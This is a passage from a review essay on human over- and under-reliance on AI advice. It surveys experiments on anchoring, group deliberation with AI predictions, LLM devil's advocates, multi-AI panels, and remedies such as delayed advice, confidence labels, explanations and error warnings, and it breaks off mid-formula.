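Rastogi and colleagues see the fall in the right-hand column as harm from anchoring. Collins replies that anyone who uses imperfect advice will do worse when it is wrong, and that these workers could have avoided this only by ignoring the AI. They also did better with the AI when it was right. The two effects cancelled out because the AI was about 60 per cent accurate, roughly the same as the workers. When they disagreed, each was therefore right about half the time, so it made little difference which answer the workers chose.

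Collins thinks that people more often move too little towards a good system than too far. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. In one group, their changes made the forecasts less accurate. His objection shows that agreement rates cannot settle whether Rastogi and colleagues' workers were anchored.

### Experiments that can separate them

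Researchers could isolate the AI's influence by changing its number at random. If they added 10 points to the AI's estimate for a random half of the pathologists and subtracted 10 for the other half, the change would be unrelated to the true percentage. Any difference between the groups' final estimates would then come from the AI's number, which would solve the problem of the fresh look. But the pathologists wouldn't know about the change, so following the altered number could still be sensible. Researchers therefore have to tell people that the advice is useless in order to detect anchoring.

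*On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (2017) reports four experiments of this kind. Participants moved their estimates towards advice that the researchers had described as useless, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for deliberate use of the advice. *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a German dissertation on the overuse of invalid advice, found that people could not completely discount numbers that a computer had supposedly generated at random. These results are better evidence of anchoring on advice than the agreement rates are, though some participants may have suspected that the numbers meant something.

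In the 2017 experiments, the quality of the advice also did not affect how strongly it anchored people. If that is right, anchoring can improve judgement when the advice is good, because people usually give advice too little weight, but it does harm when the advice is worthless.

Researchers can also vary when people see the advice. Suppose one group of analysts estimates a cargo at 400 tonnes, then sees an AI's estimate of 500 and settles on 430. A comparable group sees the AI's estimate before opening the file and settles on 470. Both groups end up with the same evidence, so the order should make no difference. The 40-tonne gap would show that people rely too much on whichever number comes first. The experiment would also have to measure accuracy to show which group came closer to relying on the AI's estimate by the right amount.

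### First answers and first impressions

The analysts who settled on 430 may have anchored on their own first answer. Schultze (2015) notes that in most research on advice, participants first give an answer of their own. Anchoring on that answer may contribute to their giving advice too little weight. The pathologists had a two-week break and probably forgot most of their first estimates, which may be one reason they seemed to give the AI more weight than the 30 per cent that people typically give advice.

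People can also anchor on their first impression of how good a system is. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked 110 students to check whether the staff in 30 cooking videos had followed a set of kitchen rules. The students used an AI tool that searched the videos for actions and objects. They all worked through the same rules, but some began with rules the tool handled well and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

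Students who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the latter group later underestimated its accuracy on the things it did well. These effects were modest, with the order explaining about 6 per cent of the variation in each case. Explaining the tool's results did not significantly change the number of errors.

The extra errors are not clear evidence of bias, because students who had seen only the tool's strengths had reason to trust it when they reached the harder rules. The later underestimates are stronger evidence of bias, because by then both groups had seen the tool's strengths and weaknesses. Still, the students chose their own searches, so they may not have seen exactly the same results.

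Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found much smaller effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face in a blurred photograph. In the first experiment, the boxes were right 60 per cent of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent during the session for some people and fell from 80 to 40 per cent for others. People who saw many errors early were slightly less inclined to accept wrong boxes on difficult images. Their final boxes overlapped with the AI's wrong ones by 19 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent for people who saw most of the errors late. Both groups were equally accurate overall and gave the AI almost identical trust ratings.

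In the second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues told participants that the AI had received an update between two sessions. The AI's performance in the first session then had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with it in the second. Participants may have reset their expectations because of the supposed update.

The two studies' results may differ because the AI was easier to check in one than in the other. Pesenti and colleagues' participants could see the whole photograph, while Nourani and colleagues' students needed the tool to search 30 videos. An analyst who uses AI to search thousands of documents is in a position more like the students', so her first few searches could have a lasting effect on how much she trusts later ones.

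### Can a language model reduce anchoring?

An AI system might also protect people from anchors that come from other sources. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested this with Gemini Flash 2.5, a large language model (LLM) made by Google. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports experiments with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Some participants had no access to the model, some could choose to consult it, and some had to consult it before answering. Others had to consult a version that asked questions to help them reflect and was instructed not to give answers.

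To test anchoring, BIT asked participants whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below either 100 or 50,000, and told them this number was random. Participants then estimated the true figure, which is about 9,900. Among those without the model, seeing 50,000 instead of 100 raised the median estimate by about 24,000. Among those who had to consult the ordinary model, the increase was only about 2,000. Optional access reduced the effect by about 14,000. The version that asked questions reduced it by about 4,000, which was not statistically significant.

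The model probably helped mainly by giving people a better anchor than the random one. BIT had told the model it could give its best guess, and among people who saw the anchor of 100, having to consult it raised the median estimate by about 8,000, towards the true figure. A language model can draw on published birth statistics, but it has no such source for the weight of a particular ship's cargo. People might follow a wrong estimate just as readily.

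The model's effect on other biases varied. The table shows the size of each bias in percentage points.

| Bias | No model | Had to consult the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a worse meeting room after paying for it (sunk cost) | 29 | 16 |
| Abandoning the better route after one bad trip (outcome bias) | 32 | 10 |
| Rejecting a cheap subscription after seeing a poor-value extra option (decoy effect) | 10 | 30 |

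The model made the decoy effect worse. The decoy was a print-only magazine subscription that cost the same as print and online access together. BIT found in its own tests that the model could identify this option as a decoy and still recommend the expensive combined subscription as the most logical choice. Without the decoy, the model could steer people towards the cheap subscription.

Although the sample was large, these results are less secure because many people dropped out of the groups that had to use the model. About 94 per cent of those without the model finished, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to consult the ordinary version and 65 per cent of those who had to consult the version that asked questions. Those who left differed from those who stayed, for example in age and income. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions, some of the effects could shrink substantially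 or reverse.

BIT then removed the model and gave everyone new questions about sunk costs and decoys. The groups did not differ significantly, so neither the benefit for sunk costs nor the harm from the decoy appears to have carried over. However, participants had only one short exchange about each bias, and longer use might have different effects. BIT did not repeat the anchoring test without the model, but learning only how many babies are born in America is unlikely to improve someone's next estimate.

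## Experiments with groups that receive AI advice

A second person might notice an error in AI advice that the first one missed, but two people who read the same advice may also make the same mistake and treat their agreement as confirmation. Only a few experiments have compared groups with individuals who received the same advice, and their participants were mostly students and online workers.

### Two-person crews

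Skitka and her colleagues had found that students in a simulated flight task missed events and followed wrong instructions from an automated aid. They repeated the task to see whether a second crew member would help, with 48 students flying alone and 96 flying in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

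One- and two-person crews together averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone on either. Skitka gives only these combined averages, so the second person may have helped slightly. A large benefit is unlikely, because the experiment had 48 crews of each size and would very probably have detected one. If both members had watched independently and a pair had erred only when both did, pairs would have made nearly one and a half fewer errors of each kind than people alone.

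The co-pilots' arithmetic may have left them little attention for the gauges. People may also relax when someone else shares the responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes of light made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. In a NASA simulation, professional pilots in two-person crews still made automation errors, but no pilots flew alone, so the simulation could not show whether the second pilot helped.

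The crews also received different training. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was also told that they must check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The groups averaged 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 commission errors respectively. Only the third group made significantly fewer than the others, and it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction prompts people to check, but they get no prompt when the aid gives no instruction. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no significant effect on either type of error.

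### Do groups rely on AI more than individuals?

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants saw eight facts, such as age and earlier crimes, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used. Ninety-three participants worked alone. The rest worked in 49 groups of three and 43 pairs that had lost a third member. Each group or pair discussed each case in a chat room until all its members chose the same answer. Everyone judged eight practice cases with feedback, then six more cases without feedback. Participants saw the AI's prediction before they gave any answer.

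| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 63% | 76% |
| Followed wrong advice | 53% | 68% |
| Gave the right answer | 55% | 58% |

Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Groups and individuals were similarly poor at telling good advice from bad, with both scoring about 0.25 on d′, a measure from signal detection theory.

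Whether groups' extra agreement with the AI does harm depends on how accurate the AI is. COMPAS was right about only 57 per cent of the defendants in the pool, so the extra agreement prevented about as many errors as it caused. If COMPAS had been right 80 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, groups would have been right in 67 per cent of cases and individuals in 60 per cent. Groups over-relied on the AI more than individuals did, but they also under-relied on it less, and an accurate system could make that worthwhile.

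Working in groups may also have a benefit that the average doesn't show. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, but the gap for groups was 2 points. Four other measures of fairness showed no significant difference between groups and individuals.

### How the AI entered the discussion

Chiang and colleagues read the chat logs to find out how groups used the prediction. Some groups began by saying whether they agreed with it, so it served as a reference point for the discussion. This could have anchored them, but the individuals also saw the prediction first and could have been anchored too. Discussion might strengthen anchoring if every member is anchored, or weaken it if someone disagrees. The experiment did not separate these two effects.

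Other groups used the AI as a tiebreaker. In one group, one member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

Tie-breaking could account for most of the groups' extra reliance. If each member is as likely to accept advice as the people working alone were, and members form their views independently, a group of three that follows its majority will accept wrong advice about 54 per cent of the time, hardly more than one person does. Under the same assumptions, a pair that always sides with the AI when divided will accept wrong advice 78 per cent of the time, because it rejects the advice only when both members do. With 49 groups of three and 43 such pairs, the overall rates would be 77 per cent for right advice and 65 per cent for wrong advice, close to the 76 and 68 per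 cent in the experiment. This match does not prove that pairs behaved this way, but comparing pairs with groups of three would be an easy test.

Chiang and colleagues' comparison of groups by cognitive diversity counts against this explanation. They measured diversity by how differently members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge in an earlier session without AI. Diverse groups should disagree more and so need a tiebreaker more often, but they agreed with the AI in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the other groups. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate. Only 13 of the 92 groups counted as diverse, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. Pairs could also qualify as diverse more easily than groups of three, in which all three members had to differ from one another.

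Sometimes a confident member persuaded a group to reject the AI's prediction. In one chat, a participant thought the case could go either way and mentioned that the AI predicted reoffending. Another objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile, and the others agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's prediction when their members have weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member strongly disagrees. If so, the group is following its most confident member. There was slight evidence that confidence went with accuracy, since groups were more confident than individuals when they rightly rejected the AI's prediction, but not significantly more confident when they wrongly rejected it.

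### One AI as a common source

An AI system can make a group less accurate, even without discussion, by giving its members the same errors. The five analysts described earlier are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their majority is right 84 per cent of the time when their errors are independent. If they all use one AI that is also right 70 per cent of the time, and all copy its answer in a random half of cases, the group is only as accurate as the AI in those cases. Its overall accuracy therefore falls to 77 per cent, halfway between 84 and 70. Each analyst is still right 70 per cent of the time, so an experiment that measured only individual accuracy would not detect the loss.

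The loss is slightly larger if each analyst copies the AI in a different random half of the cases. When the AI is right, each analyst is right 85 per cent of the time and the majority 97 per cent. When the AI is wrong, each analyst is right 35 per cent of the time and the majority 24 per cent. Overall, the majority is right in 75 per cent of cases.

A better AI can still make the group's judgement worse while improving every member's. The table is again based on the assumption that all five members copy the AI in the same half of the cases.

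| The AI's accuracy | Each analyst | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% |
| 80% | 75% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% | 87% |

With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, each analyst's accuracy rises by five points, but the group's falls by two. The AI helps the group only if it is more accurate than the group's own vote, which is a higher standard than being more accurate than one analyst. An agency that tested the system on analysts working alone could easily miss the drop in group accuracy.

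The example assumes that the analysts' errors are independent before they use the AI. Real colleagues often make the same mistakes even without AI, and an AI might correct them. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of this from two experiments at a Chinese hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. AI help while diagnosing reduced the errors novices shared, and simulated committees of these novices gained more from majority voting. Novices who had AI help only during training shared more errors than those who had it while diagnosing.

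This is probably because novices misread the same difficult scans in the same way, so the AI corrects a shared error if it reads those scans correctly. Experienced analysts with different specialities may share fewer errors, so AI advice may do more harm to their group judgement. The experiments simulated committees by counting votes, so they do not show how the novices would have influenced each other in a meeting.

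### Seeing the AI before or after the discussion

If AI advice anchors a discussion, a group might do better to talk first and consult the AI afterwards. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared the two orders using 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that gave 13 correct answers and six wrong ones. Its first nine answers were correct, to build trust. Master's students worked alone or in groups of four, and everyone first answered privately. Some groups then discussed the puzzle for a minute, gave a joint answer, and had another minute to consider the chatbot's answer. Other groups saw the chatbot's answer first and had two minutes to discuss it.

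Groups that saw the AI first ended with 79 per cent of their answers right, compared with 75 per cent for groups that talked first and 69 per cent for individuals with AI. The four-point gap between the groups is less than one puzzle per group, and the experiment had only six or seven groups (the text gives six, but the statistical tests imply seven). Natali and colleagues also combined the members' private answers, which showed that groups that saw the AI first had started out better, at 58 per cent compared with 50. The groups that talked first therefore improved slightly more. They also had half as much time to consider the advice, so the experiment can't show which order is better.

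The results do not clearly support the abstract's claim that discussion with peers is "the most powerful booster of human performance". Among the groups that talked first, discussion reduced total errors from 38 to 32. Errors then fell to 19 in the next minute, when the groups had the AI's answer. Some of that second improvement may have come from further discussion, but the AI seems to have helped at least as much as talking did.

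In this experiment, the AI misled groups less often than it misled individuals, the opposite of what Chiang and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference. A member who solves a logic puzzle can often show the others why the AI is wrong, but nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. Natali and colleagues' students had also answered privately first, so they had their own views to defend. Most intelligence questions are more like predicting reoffending than solving a logic puzzle, although an analyst who notices an impossible date may be able to prove her point.

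### Language models that argue against the group

A language model can also provide disagreement when a group has none. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, who again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each person answered privately, saw an AI system's prediction and joined a group discussion. The majority's final answer then became the group's decision. The researchers had excluded Black defendants with few earlier crimes from the system's training data. The system was right about only 37.5 per cent of such defendants in the test cases, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others.

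In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, acted as a devil's advocate. It argued against either the system's prediction or the group's initial majority, and either asked three critical questions at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion.

Only the version that replied throughout and challenged the prediction significantly improved accuracy over groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points, and was barely significant (p = 0.047). One such result could easily be due to chance when four versions are tested. Challenging the majority had no significant effect on accuracy, and none of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendant covered by the system's training data, although groups most needed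 help with the others. The researchers had not told GPT-3.5 about the gap in the data.

A devil's advocate that always opposes the AI gives no indication of whether the AI is wrong. It can help only if its objections lead people to think of better reasons. This may have happened, since discussions with the most successful version were about 200 words longer. A newer model would probably argue better, including against correct predictions.

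People in the most accurate groups, which had a devil's advocate, rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people in groups without a devil's advocate did. A team that chooses its methods by how well meetings seem to go might therefore drop a method that improves accuracy.

Experiments that measure only how people feel call for caution. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups made business decisions, such as whom to promote. The seniors could award the junior a bonus, and the junior's instructions favoured a different choice from the seniors'. When a language model posted a counterargument after every eight messages, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Juniors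 did not feel significantly safer about speaking up, and still felt much less safe than the seniors (4.1 compared with 6.2). The experiment did not measure whether decisions improved.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, with 24 groups, in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. Juniors could send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. So hiding who disagrees may not be enough to protect a junior analyst, even if it brings her objection into the discussion.

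AI can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation*, researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT ran 391 small-group discussions.

According to *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who first reflected on the issue with a chatbot had discussions that scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who did not. The score does not cover whether people reach the right answer, and a good discussion can still end in a wrong one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people who had judged a debate then deliberated together. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 per cent, while their accuracy barely changed, from 63 to 62 per cent.

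### Panels of several AIs

A group can also consist of one analyst who asks several AI systems the same question. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to advice from such groups of AIs. In their main experiment, 260 online workers in Japan each judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered alone, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right in 70 per cent of cases.

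Advice from three AIs improved accuracy more than advice from one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task. The number of AIs made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one on any task.

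The AIs were decision trees (simple models that sort cases by a series of questions) trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped. If the errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that a larger panel also confused people when it was nearly evenly split. With about 30 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from five AIs.

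Agreement among the AIs strongly affected what people did. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-AI panel.

| Task | Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | Kept a right answer, panel split | Switched to the right answer, panel unanimous | Switched to the right answer, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
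| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

On every task, people over-relied on the AI panel more when it was unanimous. A single dissenting AI reduced this over-reliance, but it also made people less likely to accept a correct majority. Following a unanimous panel more readily is sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often. The harm comes from treating three overlapping opinions as three independent ones, and these figures don't measure how much of the extra reliance was excessive.

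With five AIs, one dissenter made people significantly less likely to switch to the majority's answer on reoffending and dating, but not on incomes. This did not make them more accurate. When participants initially disagreed with the panel about reoffending, their final answers were right 67 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37 per cent if one AI dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign dissent at random. It arose when the AIs happened to disagree, and those cases may have been harder. If an agency added an artificial dissenter to every panel, people would probably conform less, but they might reject as much good advice as bad.

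In a second experiment, giving the three AIs names, faces and a conversational style had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. This suggests that people treated the AIs' agreement mainly as evidence and responded less to social pressure. However, some participants did report feeling pressure, and the AIs, unlike a senior colleague, could not damage their careers.

### What researchers have not yet tested

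These experiments compare groups with individuals, different orders of discussion, and discussions with and without a devil's advocate. Tie-breaking and deference to a confident member appear in chat logs, but the researchers did not vary them. Other links between group shortcuts and AI advice are inferences from research on groups without AI.

One such inference concerns information cascades, in which people follow earlier speakers and stop revealing their own evidence. If everyone reads the AI's answer before a meeting, the AI is in effect the first speaker. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time and each of five analysts has independent evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. No single analyst's evidence is strong enough to outweigh the AI's answer, so each sensibly repeats it, and the group is right 90 per cent of the time, no better than the AI alone. If the analysts wrote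 down what their own evidence suggested and overruled the AI only when at least four of them opposed it, they would be right about 92.5 per cent of the time. The gain is small because the AI is already so accurate.

When a group has a hidden profile, an AI that has read only the team's common file will base its answer on what everyone already knows, and may reinforce the wrong choice. If it also has each member's private notes, it could reveal facts that the discussion would miss. In secret work, however, people may not be allowed to give it all of those notes.

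Differences in rank may matter most in practice. In the cargo ship example, the senior analyst has read the AI's paragraph and speaks first, so her colleagues cannot tell whether she is giving her own judgement or repeating the AI's. Lee and colleagues studied rank without an AI that recommended an answer, while Chiang and colleagues studied AI recommendations among anonymous strangers of equal rank. An experiment could study both by varying whether the senior member has seen the AI's answer, whether she speaks first, and whether the team shares one AI or uses several that make different errors.

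## Trials of ways to improve reliance

Every remedy for over-reliance is based on an assumption about what causes it. Making people answer before they see the advice should help if they anchor on it or don't think for themselves. Confidence scores should help if people can't tell which answers are doubtful, explanations if they can't see where an answer came from, and warnings if they forget that the system makes mistakes. Devil's advocates should help if nobody would otherwise voice the objection. A trial can therefore test the assumption along with the remedy.

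### Answering first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the photographs. In some conditions, workers immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In others, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often workers found the right ingredient. The bottom row is approximate because it is calculated from the other two.

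| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The three delaying designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but workers still did much worse than those without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so workers must have used fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from committing to an answer first, choosing to see the AI's suggestion, or just having more time.

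Buçinca and colleagues report that the delaying designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This was true for choosing the best replacement, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 points for those who enjoy such thinking and 17 for the others). The designs may therefore help the two groups more equally than the abstract suggests.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a working AI model that was correct for about 92.5 per cent of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and had to ask for it for the other half, which they did only 27 per cent of the time. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate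 when it was wrong, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was about the same. People were more inclined to follow the answer when they had asked for it than when they saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

In another experiment, 86 people answered alone, saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from their answer, and could then change their minds. Their first answers were right about 88 per cent of the time and their final answers 93.2 per cent. When the same people saw the verdict from the start, they were right 92.3 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different.

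| | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 94% correct | 96% correct |
| AI wrong | 72% correct | 62% correct |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The first experiment weakly supports this, but this table shows the opposite. Their conclusion is based on the cases in which people saw the advice. In the disagreement design, people saw the advice only after choosing the other answer, so they unsurprisingly accepted it less often.

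They attribute the low figure of 62 per cent to mistakes that the person and the AI shared, which never triggered the advice. But people's first answers were right for about 74 per cent of these pairs, so shared mistakes alone would have left the figure at 74. The rest of the drop came from people who gave up a right answer when the AI objected. The AI was wrong about only three pairs in every 40, so these percentages are fairly imprecise.

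Showing advice only when the system disagrees with the analyst still has a serious weakness, because it doesn't catch mistakes they share. If both mistake pump crates for weapons parts, she gets no prompt to look again and may take the lack of advice as confirmation.

Another limitation of having people answer first is that it may reduce the AI's influence only by making them give more weight to their own answer. That would improve decisions when the AI is poor, but worsen them when it is much better than its user.

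### Confidence scores

Showing people an AI's confidence score could help them judge when to be sceptical, so that they need not always be. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The researchers classed the label as well calibrated on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated on seven, where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

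Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with well-calibrated labels and by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated ones. The paper reports reliance as odds ratios, which convert roughly to these shares:

| | AI's confidence high | AI's confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | Just over 60% | Under 20% |
| Gave up a right first answer when the AI was wrong | About a third | About one in eight |

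People followed the AI more when it seemed sure, and this habit accounts for all four figures. The advantage of well-calibrated labels follows almost automatically, because the habit helped only with those labels. Participants had no way of knowing which labels to believe, and each person saw both kinds in one session.

Calibration usually means that a system's confidence scores match how often it is right. A system that gives every answer a score of 70 per cent, and is right 70 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can't use its scores to decide which answers to doubt. She needs scores that are clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a language model sounds equally sure of everything, its tone doesn't help her, and if it sounds most sure when it is wrong, she would do better not to see a score.

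Every AI answer in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment had a label, so they could not show that labels are better than none. The well-calibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles from the other labels, and everyone did the puzzles in the same order, so some of the 18-point gap may be due to the puzzles themselves.

### Explanations

An explanation can make people more likely to accept advice, right or wrong, if they take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which this happened, and argue that people seldom check each explanation, because checking takes effort, and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the system.

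If effort keeps people from checking, explanations should help when they make checking easy. An analyst can check the explanation "the crates were on board by 3 March, according to photograph 6" by looking at the photograph, but she has little to check if the explanation is "the crates match those in last year's seizure". In the experiment on emissions figures, workers caught simple errors far more often than subtle ones, which suggests that people do make easy checks.

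The meal experiment suggests that an explanation that is easy to check may not help people who see no reason to check it. The AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. A worker could have noticed that the rice was missing from the list by glancing at the plate. Yet when the AI was wrong, workers who saw its suggestion from the start found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. Some didn't know which foods are high in carbohydrates, but about half of the workers without AI got the same photographs right.

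Explanations may also defeat their own purpose. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. All of them saw an AI's recommendation, and about half also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to it. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

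Perceived transparency appears to have had competing effects in the statistical model. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong recommendation, after adjustment for their trust in the AI and the responsibility they assigned to it (an effect of −0.26). But they also trusted the AI more and held it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers (+0.21 through trust and +0.22 through responsibility). These effects sum to +0.17, so people who saw the AI as more transparent followed more wrong advice overall. They also switched from wrong answers to right ones more often, by almost the same amount.

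This fits the link between off-loading responsibility and errors in the simulated flight experiment, but it has the same weakness. People answered the questions after the task, so some may have called the AI competent and responsible to justify having followed it. Matschak and colleagues varied only whether people saw explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and switching to wrong answers was 0.1, too weak to be statistically significant with 200 people. The experiment gives a plausible reason why explanations might have little net effect, but it is not good evidence that they made reliance worse.

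A bare number seems even less useful as an explanation. In a third face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues always showed the 77 participants the AI's verdict and let them ask how similar it had rated the two faces. Participants asked in 12 per cent of cases when the verdict was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But they followed the AI less after asking, which made them less accurate when its verdict was right.

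### Reminders that AI can be wrong

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested a simple remedy, a warning shown once at the start. Participants in three experiments looked at images of invented tissue samples and used the majority cell colour, dark or light, to decide whether each patient had a made-up disease. An AI labelled the first 60 samples, 50 correctly and ten incorrectly. The ten mislabelled samples all had the same 60:40 mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

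The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two wordings of the same information: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" and "80% … are correct". The other two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general reminder that AI systems "are not infallible". The table shows the error rate on samples whose mix the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was switched off |
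|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | None | 30% | 28% |
| Second | General reminder | 17% | 14% |
| Third | None | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General reminder | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General reminder, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general reminder nearly halved these errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the reminder still protected people once the AI was off, because the reminded group then did about as well as people who had never used the AI, while the unreminded group did worse. But the reminded and unreminded groups did not differ significantly, so the protection is uncertain. The wording effect is also uncertain, because students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing,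 but only in the second half of the AI phase, and not significantly fewer than those who read "80% correct".

The reminders did not noticeably increase the rejection of correct advice, raising the error rate by at most two points on equally difficult samples that the AI labelled correctly. This may be because the task was easy. People could see which colour was in the majority, so they had little reason to reject a correct label even if they distrusted the AI. An analyst who reads the same warning above a paragraph about hazy photographs can't check the advice so easily, and might discount everything.

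One result suggests that people can over-rely on a system even when they know it can fail. At the end of the first experiment, students who had read no accuracy figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22 per cent of the time. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17 per cent, yet they had followed the wrong labels most. They knew roughly how often the AI failed but did not act on that knowledge when its labels were wrong. This may be why adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no significant effect on flight crews.

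### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

The remedies so far are meant to make people better at judging advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure in which people do not have to judge advice. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

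The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and one AI, except that the second person works only when their vote could matter. If each person is right with probability p, the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

p² + 2ap(1 − p)

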